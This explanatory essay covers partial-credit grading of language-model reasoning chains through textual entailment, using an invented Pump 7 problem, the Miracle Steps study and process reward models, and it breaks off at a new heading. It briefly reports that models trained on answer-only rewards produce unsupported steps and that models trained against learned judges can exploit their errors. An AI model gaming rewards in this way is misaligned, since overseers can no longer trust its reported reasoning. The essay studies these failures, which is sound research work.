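# Partial credit for reasoning by textual entailment, and the problem of rewarding plausible but unsupported steps

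## Reasoning chains, steps and textual entailment

Language models often work through a hard problem in writing before they answer it. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, can mark only the answer or give partial credit for the steps leading to it. To decide which steps deserve credit, graders commonly use the idea of textual entailment from research on language, and check whether one piece of text follows from another. This is difficult mostly because some steps sound as if they follow from what came before but do not.

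Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide what a grader sees into a query (the question plus any accompanying evidence), a trace and an answer. Their trace is a reasoning chain, the sequence of written steps that leads from a problem to a final answer. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Some graders split the chain at the end of each sentence and others at blank lines, and the resulting steps can differ a good deal in size between models.

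A step is a claim and its support. Its cited premises are the given facts and earlier steps listed as that support. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) uses P-FOLIO, a dataset in which human writers recorded the cited premises for every step. One problem concerns LG34, a monitor in a lab. The writer first concludes that LG34 costs less than its original price, citing the facts that LG34 is in the lab and that all the lab's monitors cost less than they used to. If the writer hadn't cited the fact that LG34 is in the lab, the step would not follow from its cited premises, even though that fact would still be in the problem. When a chain has no citations, a grader has to treat the query or the previous steps as the support.

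### The Pump 7 problem

An invented problem of the same kind makes the ideas easier to hold on to. It gives six facts:

- P1: Every pump in the east wing was inspected in March.
- P2: Every pump inspected in March has a new valve.
- P3: Pump 7 is in the east wing.
- P4: Every pump with a new valve and a pressure gauge is certified.
- P5: Pump 7 passed the April pressure test.
- P6: Every pump that passed that test is certified.

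The question is whether Pump 7 is certified. A candidate answers yes, with this chain (cited premises in brackets):

- S1: Pump 7 was inspected in March (P1, P3).
- S2: It has a new valve (S1, P2).
- S3: It has a pressure gauge, since new valves come with gauges (S2).
- S4: It is certified (S2, S3, P4).

The chain reads smoothly, but S3 has a fault. To describe the fault exactly, we need to specify what "follows" means, because the word has at least two meanings in this field.

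### Textual entailment

In 2005 PASCAL, a European research network, ran a contest called the Recognising Textual Entailment challenge. Each program received pairs of short texts, a text T and a hypothesis H, and had to decide whether T entailed H. The organisers wanted a single task to test an ability that many language programs need. For example, a program that answers "Who painted 'The Scream'?" has to recognise that a news report about the recovery of the stolen painting "The Scream" by Edvard Munch entails that Munch painted it. Programs that summarise articles or extract facts from them need the same ability.

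Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, gave the definition that most later work starts from. A text T entails a hypothesis H if, typically, "a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". The definition therefore relies on a reader's judgment and some background knowledge. The organisers let the annotators who labelled the text-hypothesis pairs assume that a company has a CEO and that a CEO is an employee, but not that Yahoo bought Overture for 1.63 billion dollars. They also told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain.

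Even with these instructions, a second judge agreed with the first on only about 80% of the pairs. The organisers discarded the rest, then dropped a further 13% that looked controversial, so the final dataset left out about a third of the original pairs. Discarding pairs was sensible for a contest, but a grader of reasoning chains has to mark every step the candidate wrote, including the awkward ones.

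The first contest had only two labels, true and false. In 2008, *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, separated cases where T contradicts H from those where T doesn't settle whether H is true. It labeled the latter "unknown", though they are now usually called "neutral". *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which uses the same three-way division. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a set of examples from the corpus that all share the premise "A person on a horse jumps over a broken down airplane."

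| Label | Meaning | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true | A person is outdoors, on a horse. |
| Contradiction | A reader would conclude that it is false | A person is at a diner, ordering an omelette. |
| Neutral | The premise does not settle it | A person is training his horse for a competition. |

A hypothesis can be likely and still be neutral. In one of the 2008 pairs, the text reports that a tornado killed four people at an Iowa boy scout camp where dozens of scouts had gathered. The hypothesis is that the tornado killed four boy scouts. Many readers would guess that this is true, but the dead could have included camp staff, and the official label is "unknown".

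Neutral is also the label people find hardest to apply. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) describes it as a mixed category that includes pairs on unrelated subjects as well as pairs in which the hypothesis only adds a detail that the premise lacks. The same paper cites earlier work in which annotators agreed much less often on neutral pairs than on the others. In one Stanford example, about a happy woman in a fairy costume who holds an umbrella, three of the five annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. This makes unsupported steps harder to catch, since a step that adds a plausible detail will usually belong under neutral.

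The instructions also affect how strict the test is. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) told its annotators to choose entailment only when the hypothesis is "definitely true given the premise", which is stricter than "most likely true". Two careful people, each given a different wording, could label the same pair differently without either making a mistake.

Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, object to the "most likely" wording for a different reason. Suppose a text says that John entered a million-ticket raffle. John almost certainly lost, but the text leaves open who won, so they deny that it entails that he lost. They would instead require that a typical reader be justified in inferring H itself, not just that H is probable. I think the raffle is a good reason not to treat a high probability as proof that something follows.

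### What an entailment model does

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, is a program that has learned to assign these labels. It takes in a premise and a hypothesis and returns three probabilities that add up to one, one for each label. For the horse and the competition, it might return 0.10 for entailment, 0.05 for contradiction and 0.85 for neutral. It learns from pairs that people have labelled, and the Stanford corpus alone has more than 500,000 of them.

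Many of these models are what Lee and Hockenmaier call cross-encoders, in which a single network processes both texts together and can relate the words of one to those of the other. A grader can apply such a model to a reasoning chain by entering the cited premises (or the query, or the earlier steps) as the premise and the step's claim as the hypothesis.

The entailment probability is roughly an estimate of how well the label "entailment" fits the pair, given the labels in the training data, so it depends on whatever standard the annotators applied. It is easy to misread as the probability that the claim is true. The output also includes no reason, so even a high probability does not identify the background assumptions that would make the step follow.

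### Logical entailment

A set of premises S logically entails a conclusion C, written S ⊨ C, when C is true in every case in which all the premises in S are true, regardless of what a typical reader would infer. One way to test this is to look for a possible case in which all the premises are true and C is false. The entailment fails if there is such a case, however far-fetched, and holds otherwise.

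One pair in the 2005 contest meets the standard for textual entailment but not for logical entailment. The text describes Yemen as "an Arab, Islamic and independent sovereign state", and the hypothesis is that the national language of Yemen is Arabic. The annotators marked the pair true, and most readers would agree. But Korman and colleagues point out that a country could fit that description and have no national language. The reader supplies the missing premise from general knowledge about countries and their languages.

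The PASCAL organisers knowingly accepted inferences that the text does not strictly guarantee. *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) discusses a pair in which the text reports that a shootout in May 1993 killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. In theory, he could have been wounded in 1993 and died of his wounds in 1994, but the pair counts as true because nobody would normally read the report that way.

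Entailment can also depend on the meanings of words. "John bought a novel" seems to guarantee "John bought a book", since novels are books. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) would call this semantic entailment, because the conclusion holds in every possible world where the premise does, with the words keeping their ordinary meanings. Formal logic treats "novel" and "book" as arbitrary labels, so the inference needs an extra premise that every novel is a book. The difference hardly matters in the Pump 7 problem, because the facts state the links between east wing, inspection, valve and certificate.

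The same paper calls the annotator's standard "entailment by democracy" and accepts it as reasonable for studying how people use language every day. But if we are marking a chain of reasoning to find out whether the candidate has shown that Pump 7 is certified, knowing that most readers would have accepted a step doesn't help much.

Logical entailment is usually a stricter test than textual entailment, but not always. Contradictory premises logically entail everything. In an example from Korman and colleagues, the claim that Oswego both is and is not New York's capital logically entails that El Paso is the capital of Texas, which no reasonable reader would infer. Ansari and Liza therefore check the cited premises for consistency and don't count a step that passes only because its premises contradict each other. Difficult mathematics is another exception. The axioms of set theory logically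 entail that every whole number above 1 is either prime or a unique product of primes, but a typical reader of the axioms would not infer this.

Korman and colleagues use this example to show that one can write out the proof in steps so small that each textually entails the next, even though the axioms do not textually entail the theorem. So textual entailment, unlike logical entailment, does not reliably carry over from the start of a chain to its end. Uncertainty causes a similar problem, because a series of very probable steps can end in a much less probable conclusion. But if every step follows logically and the given facts are true, the final answer must also be true.

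### Valid steps and true claims

A step is valid if its claim follows from its cited premises, and a claim is true if it matches the facts. Validity and truth can each occur without the other, though people often confuse them.

"The moon is made of green cheese, so the moon is made of cheese" is a valid step, though its premise and conclusion are both false. A step can also be invalid when both claims are true, as in "Albany is the capital of New York, so Austin is the capital of Texas."

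Lee and Hockenmaier similarly distinguish validity from groundedness, which is agreement with the information in the query. For example, the step "Albert Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded if the query gives the year as 1955. It is also invalid if earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, since those premises lead to 1955. A grader who checks only one of these properties can miss a failure of the other. Lee and Hockenmaier also found that researchers define "valid" more or less strictly. Some require that earlier steps entail the new one, while others require only that the new step not contradict them, a standard that almost any harmless invented detail would meet.

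### Where the Pump 7 chain breaks

S1 is valid because P1 covers every pump in the east wing and P3 puts Pump 7 there. S2 is valid for a similar reason, with P2 as the general rule. S4, taken on its own, is also valid, because under P4 Pump 7 is certified if it has both a new valve and a pressure gauge.

S3 cites only S2, the claim that Pump 7 has a new valve. But S3 does not follow from S2, or even from the whole list of facts, because all six facts could be true if Pump 7 had no gauge. The pump could still be in the east wing, have had its March inspection and have its new valve, so P1, P2 and P3 would remain true. P4 would also remain true, since it applies only to pumps that have both a valve and a gauge. Pump 7 could still have passed the April test and be certified, as P5 and P6 require.

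The facts do not rule the gauge out either, since all six would still be true if Pump 7 had one. The right label for S3 is therefore neutral, and whether it is true remains unknown.

S3 sounds reasonable because of the clause "since new valves come with gauges". S3 would follow directly if the problem had included that as a seventh fact, but the candidate brought it in from outside. It isn't the kind of common knowledge that Dagan and colleagues let their annotators assume, although a fitter who works with these pumps might know it. Because readers differ in what they know, Korman and colleagues argue that textual entailment is always relative to some group of readers. If anything, the facts point the other way, because P4 lists the valve and the gauge as separate conditions, which would be odd if one always came with the other. The April pressure test may suggest a gauge, but an inspector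 could have brought a portable one.

The final answer is still correct, but the candidate's chain uses neither of the facts that establish it. Pump 7 passed the April test (P5) and every pump that passed is certified (P6), so Pump 7 is certified whether or not it has a gauge.

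## All-or-nothing answer grading and what partial credit changes

A grader that looks only at the final answer would give the Pump 7 candidate full marks. Write a for the candidate's final answer and a* for the reference answer, the one accepted as correct. The rule for answer grading is then:

mark = 1 if a matches a*, otherwise 0

Under this rule, the mark does not depend on the reasoning chain, so the candidate could have replaced S1 to S4 with four irrelevant sentences and received the same mark.

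All-or-nothing grading is crude, but it has advantages. The most obvious is that there is much less text to check. For the grade-school maths problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a final answer takes one to four tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), while a worked solution takes hundreds. Answer grading is also reproducible, since a program that compares two strings returns the same result every time. A language model acting as judge may score the same answer differently from one run to the next. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) explains that averaging several runs evens out this variation but leaves any consistent bias in place.

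Confident prose in the chain also can't affect the result under this rule. In the same study, exact matching accepted none of 26 wrong answers to open-ended questions, but it rejected 48 of 115 right ones, in some cases only because they paraphrased the reference answer. A looser rule, which checked whether one text contained the other, rejected only 19 right answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. Problems with whole-number answers mostly avoid this difficulty, which is one reason so much of the research uses them.

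### Bad reasoning with full marks, sound work with none

The Pump 7 chain gets full marks even though its conclusion depends on S3, which is unsupported. This error is especially likely with yes-or-no questions, since a candidate who guessed at random would get full marks half the time.

Answer grading can also fail in the other direction. Suppose a warehouse receives 14 crates of 24 lamps, throws out 36 broken lamps and shares the rest equally among 12 shops. How many lamps does each shop get? A candidate writes:

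- 14 × 24 = 336 lamps arrive.
- 336 − 36 = 300 lamps are left.
- 300 ÷ 12 = 24 lamps go to each shop.

The correct answer is 25, so this candidate gets 0, the same mark as someone who multiplied every number in the question together. Most teachers would want to give the candidate some credit. If each valid step earned an equal share, the lamp chain would get 2/3. The Pump 7 chain would get 3/4, or 1/2 if credit stopped at the first unsupported step, so the score depends heavily on the formula for combining steps.

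It is hard to say how common late slips are. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the earliest wrong step in 3,400 model-written maths solutions, and a large share of the errors came early. But for the grade-school problems, "early" meant the first four steps, and the flawed solutions averaged only 5.3 steps.

### The Miracle Steps study

There is much better evidence on right answers with bad reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning. The model writes solutions, a grader marks them, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. Their grader used the answer-only rule, scoring each solution 1 or 0.

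They then collected 680 of the trained model's solutions, four for each of 170 problems from four maths benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, drafted a list of ways flawed reasoning had reached a right answer. Four annotators with advanced training in maths checked the solutions by hand and refined the list, which in its final form had six types.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule for every n | 21 |
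| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | "Cancels" the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle Steps | After some confused work, writes the correct value with no derivation | 21 |

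These differ in seriousness. One extra line would often fix a division by x, but nothing can fix the cancelled 6s. S3 in the Pump 7 chain is closest to an unverified assumption. A Miracle Step is more extreme because its claim has no visible support.

In one of the paper's examples, the model gets the right answer by luck. Each round of a process reflects a point, shifts it up by two and reflects it again, and the problem asks where the point started, given its position after six rounds. The model mistook the three operations in a round for three separate rounds, so it undid only two rounds. Its answer was still correct because two rounds always return a point to where it began, and so do six.

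The table of types covers 131 solutions. In the paper's comparison of human labels with Gemini's, the annotators judged 152 of the model's 403 right answers unsound, or about 38%. This figure comes from one small model on mostly difficult problems, so it is weak evidence about models in general. Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 and found unsound reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. But they had picked the 32 questions because the small model never solved them soundly, and o4-mini's solutions were so terse that the annotators sometimes struggled to assess them.

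#### Where the miracles come from

Mang and colleagues suspected that when a model writes down the right value without deriving it, it often already had the answer. They made the model give only a final answer, with no working, and collected its 64 most likely candidates. The correct answer was among them for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for those with other types of flaw.

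They considered other explanations. Simplicity is unlikely because the problems were hard for this model. Blind guessing doesn't seem enough either, since answers in one of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, can be any whole number from 0 to 999, and answers in another include formulas and functions. They conclude that the model probably remembers some answers from its earlier training data, but they describe the link as a correlation. That caution seems right, because 64 guesses is a generous allowance and, with only 21 Miracle Steps in the hand-checked sample, the gap between 83% and 63% may depend on a few problems.

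Answer grading gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model derived it properly or jumped to it, so training on that reward gives the model no reason to stop jumping to answers.

#### What training on rubric scores changed

Mang and colleagues therefore replaced the 1-or-0 rule with a rubric reward model and kept the rest of the training the same. For each training problem, Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric listing what a good solution must do, such as check that a divisor is not zero or link each step to the next. Gemini then scored a large set of solutions against these rubrics, and the reward model, a second small model, learned to reproduce the scores.

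The main result is on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Verified Pass@1024 is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. It rose from 26.7% with answer grading to 62.6% with rubric scores, or from about 8 problems to about 19. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell by about half. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

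The improvement looks smaller in the human labels. Annotators judged the reasoning unsound in 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 correct answers, or about 33%, compared with 38% before. Sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, but the number of unsound ones hardly changed. The fall in Miracle Steps also excludes flawed solutions that Gemini had given a perfect rubric score, which are the ones a rubric cannot catch.

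Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the results, so its judgments could have favoured the model trained on its scores. Mang and colleagues compared those judgments with human labels and found nearly equal agreement for the two models, 88.4% and 87.9%. They also concede that they cannot separate the benefit of rubrics from that of a strong teacher model. On this evidence, rubric training produced more solutions with sound reasoning, but it is much less clear that it made a right answer a better sign of sound reasoning.

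### Early comparisons of outcome and process feedback

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome feedback with process feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Outcome feedback judges the final result, as answer grading does, while process feedback judges or demonstrates the steps. One model learned from whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer, and another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

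The two models got almost the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among their right answers, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the other model. The raters often disagreed, and counting only the errors that both raters saw lowers these figures to 7.9% and 4.8%. One problem was about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its reasoning included the sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

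Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score solutions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives the standard definitions. An outcome reward model takes a problem and a complete solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model takes the problem, the steps so far and the next step, and estimates the probability that the next step is correct. The outcome reward model in the 2022 study was trained to predict whether the final answer was right, but it agreed with labels of that kind only 77% of the time and with human step labels 85% of the time. This is probably because recognising a good step was easier for it than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that the result might be specific to maths, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

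Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reported a clearer advantage for process feedback. They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps and used them to train a process reward model built on GPT-4. A separate model then generated many solutions to each problem, and the reward model selected one. The selected solution had the right answer for 78.2% of a set of problems from MATH, a harder benchmark than GSM8K. On recent science and maths exams, this method got 72.9% of answers right, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

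The two large reward models had been trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Small reward models trained on its step-by-step verdicts did best, those trained on its verdict for the whole solution came next, and those trained on answer checking did worst. Judging the whole solution seems to help because it can catch right answers with bad reasoning, and judging each step seems to help further because it also locates the mistake.

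Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with the 2022 result to the amount of data, since a little process feedback and a lot of outcome feedback performed about equally in their experiments too. The studies also measured different things. In the 2023 paper, they judged their reward models by how often the models picked a right answer, which doesn't directly measure how often the chosen reasoning was sound. They also did not train the model that wrote the solutions.

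Human step labels are expensive, and much of the work since has looked for substitutes. Zheng and colleagues describe a popular method that labels a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. This method still grades by the final answer, but indirectly. S3 in the Pump 7 chain would probably get a good label, because most continuations from it would still end in "yes".

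These substitutes have had mixed results. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a model trained on large-scale step supervision was the best overall at finding the first error, while one trained on automatically guessed step labels did very poorly. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that training a model to judge only whether a solution's outcome is correct can also make it better at checking steps, much as Uesato and colleagues had noticed. *VeriGate* (2026) and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) point out that any process reward model is a learned judge, so a model trained against it can learn to exploit its mistakes.

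### The argument for partial credit

The case for partial credit needs three claims:

- A right or wrong answer is an incomplete sign of whether the reasoning was sound.
- A grader can judge steps separately.
- Those judgments are accurate enough to add information to the answer.

There is good evidence that right answers can rest on faulty reasoning, at least on difficult problems. In *ProcessBench*, 32.2% of the solutions with right answers on OlympiadBench contained a wrong step, as did 51.8% on Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad-level problems. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked human judges to check the proofs behind right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its accuracy when a valid proof was required, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%, though their scores on answers alone had been similar. So grading only answers can misrank models as well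 as overstate their ability. In research-level mathematics, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) report in *IMProofBench* that GPT-5.4 scored 75% on questions with a checkable answer and gave complete proofs for 49% of the main problems, although the two sets of questions only partly overlap.

A grader can judge whether S4 follows from its cited premises without settling whether S3 follows from its own, but how much credit S4 deserves is harder to decide separately because S4 relies on S3. Zheng and colleagues asked only for the earliest error because correct algebra on a wrong value is hard to label as right or wrong. In a case from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a candidate defined a graph wrongly and then applied a genuine theorem to it. A model grader added up credit item by item and missed that the wrong definition had made the later work meaningless.

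The accuracy of model graders is disputed. Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched human verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" on 89.3% of whole proofs, close to the 90.4% agreement between human judges. But graders seem to do worse when they have to award partial credit. In *RefGrader* (2025), a model marking on a scale from 0 to 7 tended to give weak and partly correct proofs too many marks, though it would have done well if it only had to judge whether proofs were correct. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which used real students' work, no model gave exactly the expert's mark more than 38% of the time.

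Polished presentation appears to be part of the reason graders give flawed proofs too much credit. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared a grader's marks with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. The grader gave a higher mark without them in over 60% of cases. Of the 20 largest disagreements, 80% involved proofs with sophisticated presentation and basic logical errors. Graders can also be too harsh. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota (2026) added a more liberal marking policy after the original one sometimes missed valid partial reasoning in a university exam.

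Even a detailed rubric misses many errors. In the Miracle Steps study, 17.6% of the solutions that reached the right answer and got 10 out of 10 from the rubric reward model still had unsound reasoning. Relying on expert judgment doesn't fully solve the problem either. Zheng and colleagues had to discard about 30% of their solutions, mostly because they could not get three out of five experts to agree on where the first error was.

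#### When step scores add little

A sceptic could doubt that step scores are worth having if right answers and sound reasoning nearly always go together, because a grader who knows whether the answer is right would learn little more from scoring the steps. On GSM8K, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in only 3.5% of solutions with right answers. In EngTrace, a benchmark of engineering problems, the correctness of the answer also nearly determines whether experts call the reasoning sound.

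A hypothetical example shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a step checker reviews 1,000 solutions with right answers, and correctly judges 90% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones. At the GSM8K rate, 35 of the solutions are unsound. The checker flags about 32 of them, but also about 97 sound solutions, so three out of four flags are wrong. At the Omni-MATH rate, 518 are unsound. The checker flags about 466 of them and about 48 sound solutions, so nine out of ten flags are right. A checker that is useful on olympiad problems could therefore do more harm than good on grade-school ones.

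The objection does assume that the grader has the right answer. The reward model in Lightman and colleagues' selection experiments had no reference answer, so a close link between sound steps and right answers helped it use the steps to find the answer.

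## Partial credit by comparison with a reference

A grader that has a full reference solution, and not just the reference answer, can give partial credit by looking for the solution's contents in the candidate's work. Teachers do much the same when they tick off the points in a model answer. The simplest score of this kind is coverage:

coverage = reference steps found in the candidate's work ÷ all reference steps

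Candidates rarely use the reference's exact words, so the grader uses textual entailment to decide whether a differently worded claim means the same thing.

### Student answers and their parts

In 2013, organisers of the textual entailment contests joined with researchers who build teaching software. Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, describe the resulting contest. Each item had a question, a reference answer and a student's answer of one or two sentences. Programs had to give the student's answer one of five labels:

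- Correct: a complete and correct paraphrase of the reference answer.
- Partially correct, incomplete: some but not all of the reference's information.
- Contradictory: an explicit contradiction of the reference.
- Irrelevant: about the subject, but without the necessary information.
- Non-domain: no subject content at all, such as "I don't know".

About a quarter of the answers belonged under "partially correct, incomplete".

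The organisers treated this as an entailment problem by asking whether the student's answer entails the reference answer. Students often leave out information that is already in the question. For example, when asked how Georgia will know which of two minerals is harder, a student replies, "The harder will leave a scratch on the other." The answer never mentions minerals, so the organisers counted the question as part of the student's text.

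Entailment still didn't match the teachers' marks exactly. The organisers labelled a sample for entailment and found that answers marked below "correct" never entailed the reference. Some "correct" answers didn't entail it either, because teachers had given credit for information the students seemed to imply or assume.

The contest was also hard for the programs of the time. Dzikovska and colleagues compared the nine teams that entered with a simple baseline that relied on overlapping words. Four teams beat the baseline on average when the task was only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

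#### Facets

A smaller pilot contest came closer to partial credit. It used reference answers that earlier researchers had split into facets, each made of two key terms and the relation between them. One question asks for a rule for deciding whether part of a plant is a fruit. The reference answer is "If a part of the plant contains seeds, that part is the fruit", and its four facets link these terms:

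- part and plant
- contains and part
- contains and seeds
- fruit and part

For each facet, a program had to decide whether the student's answer expressed it or left it unaddressed. For example, a student who says something is a fruit "if it has seeds" has expressed the link between "contains" and "seeds", while one who says it has to be sweet has not. The share of facets expressed would be the obvious partial mark, but the pilot scored only the decisions on individual facets.

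Only one team entered the pilot. Its best run had an F1 of 0.77 to 0.82, depending on the test set. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of a program's positive decisions that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. Calling every facet "unaddressed" would have scored 0.48 to 0.55, so the result is encouraging, although that baseline is easy to beat.

The fruit example also shows a weakness in marking by facets. Suppose a student writes, "If a part of the plant is the fruit, that part contains seeds." This reverses the rule, yet it appears to express all four facets, because none of them covers which claim is the condition and which is the conclusion. The organisers had left out facets that connect whole claims, along with others that were difficult to judge, including those for causes and negation. These omitted facets are some of the most important for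 grading reasoning chains.

### Answers that say more or less than the reference

*Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (Yao and Barbosa, 2024) checks entailment between an answer and the reference answer in both directions. One of its questions is where the TV show *The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed, and the only reference answer is "Oak Island". Exact matching rejects "Nova Scotia, Canada", which is less specific but still true.

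Their method first turns each question and answer into a statement, since "Oak Island" alone is not a claim that can entail anything. The reference becomes "The TV show The Curse of Oak Island is filmed on Oak Island", and the candidate's answer is converted the same way. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, then tests whether each statement entails the other, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts below are for answers to NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, and the last example is invented.

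| Candidate entails reference | Reference entails candidate | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | On Oak Island, a small island off the coast of Nova Scotia, Canada | 514 |
| Yes | Yes | Oak Island | 10,061 |
| No | Yes | Nova Scotia, Canada | 1,000 |
| No | No | Iceland | 3,470 |

The rows are ordered from best to worst. An answer in the top row contains everything in the reference and more, while one in the third row contains only part of it. Yao and Barbosa counted answers in the first three rows as correct. On NaturalQuestions, their verdicts matched human verdicts for 88% to 93% of answers, depending on which system had written them. Word matching agreed with the human verdicts for 80% to 90% of answers, and a second human agreed for about 96%.

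They also tested whether people accept answers from higher rows more often. On NaturalQuestions, people did at every level. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, people were less likely to accept answers that added information than answers equivalent to the reference. One plausible reason is that entailing the reference guarantees only that an answer includes the reference's content, so the added information can be wrong. For example, "Oak Island, off the coast of Norway" entails the reference but is false.

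#### Turning the gap into a mark

For answers in the third row, Yao and Barbosa tried to measure how far the candidate was from the reference. GPT-3.5 wrote out how to get from one to the other, and marked any outside facts or assumptions it needed. For "Nova Scotia, Canada", it wrote three steps:

1. The show is filmed on Oak Island (from the reference).
2. Oak Island is in Nova Scotia, Canada (outside fact).
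3. Therefore the show is filmed in Nova Scotia, Canada.

One of their formulas takes off 10 points for each step, 3 for each outside fact and 5 for each assumption. This answer has three steps and one outside fact, so it scores −33. In another version, GPT-3.5 read the explanation and rated how difficult the inference was on a five-point scale.

They evaluated these scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer people accepted scores higher than a randomly chosen one they rejected. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Both versions reached 0.91, compared with 0.88 when GPT-3.5 gave a score without first writing the explanation, and 0.78 for word-overlap F1.

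Word-overlap F1 does badly on answers like those about Oak Island. "Nova Scotia, Canada" shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0. The long answer in the table's top row contains both reference words but also many others, so it scores about 0.3.

An AUROC of 0.91 is good, but it shows only that the scores tend to rank acceptable answers above unacceptable ones. The human judges only accepted or rejected each answer, so their judgments can't be used to check whether "Nova Scotia" deserves half marks or some other share.

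Counting steps can also reward uninformative answers. "The show is filmed somewhere" follows from the reference in one step with no outside facts, so the formula would probably rank it above "Nova Scotia, Canada". The formula measures how hard it is to derive an answer from the reference and ignores how much of the reference's information the answer leaves out.

These results are mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and the questions had short factual answers. Yao and Barbosa doubted that the method would apply directly to longer answers with several parts, and suggested that graders would need to match smaller units of meaning. The two-way test is still useful because it distinguishes omissions from additions.

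### Matching the steps of a solution

A reasoning chain has many steps, and the candidate's seldom line up with the reference's. In the lamp problem, a reference solution might compute 14 × 24 − 36 = 300 in one line, while the candidate takes two. A grader that matched steps one to one could then fail to match the candidate's intermediate result of 336.

*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) uses a language model to compare candidate steps with the reference. The model is given the problem, the reference solution and the candidate's full chain. For each candidate step, it picks out the relevant parts of the reference, the problem and the candidate's other steps, then explains whether the step is right and labels it +1 or −1. A step can correspond to one reference step, several or none. In a manual check, about 20% of steps needed more than one match.

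This differs from coverage because it scores the candidate's steps. A step that has no counterpart in the reference can still earn +1 if it follows from the problem or from another step. Rizvi and colleagues therefore say that SPARE does not penalise valid alternative solutions. That seems plausible, but their evidence is indirect. In a manual check of 56 solutions to MATH problems and 30 to GSM8K problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model labelled 76.2% of steps correctly on MATH and 87.5% on GSM8K. The researchers broke down the errors by how many matches a step needed, not by whether the candidate had solved the problem differently from the reference.

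SPARE tended to err by accepting wrong steps. People judged 28% of the steps it labelled correct to be wrong when one match was enough, and 35% when the step needed several. Labelling steps by how often their continuations reach the right answer was about as accurate overall, but it rejected more good steps and accepted fewer bad ones. SPARE used less than half as many tokens.

The same leniency appears in process reward models trained on SPARE's labels. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the better of two such models accepted 89.2% of fully correct solutions but found the first error in only 16.0% of flawed ones. A model trained on human labels scored 90.1% and 48.0%. It was also more than twice the size and had about six times as much training data, so the labels may account for only part of the difference.

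SPARE also depends on the reference being correct, and human-written references contain errors. Rizvi and colleagues used existing clean solutions. They expected any mistakes in a reference to affect only nearby steps, but left testing this to future work.

### Checking intermediate results

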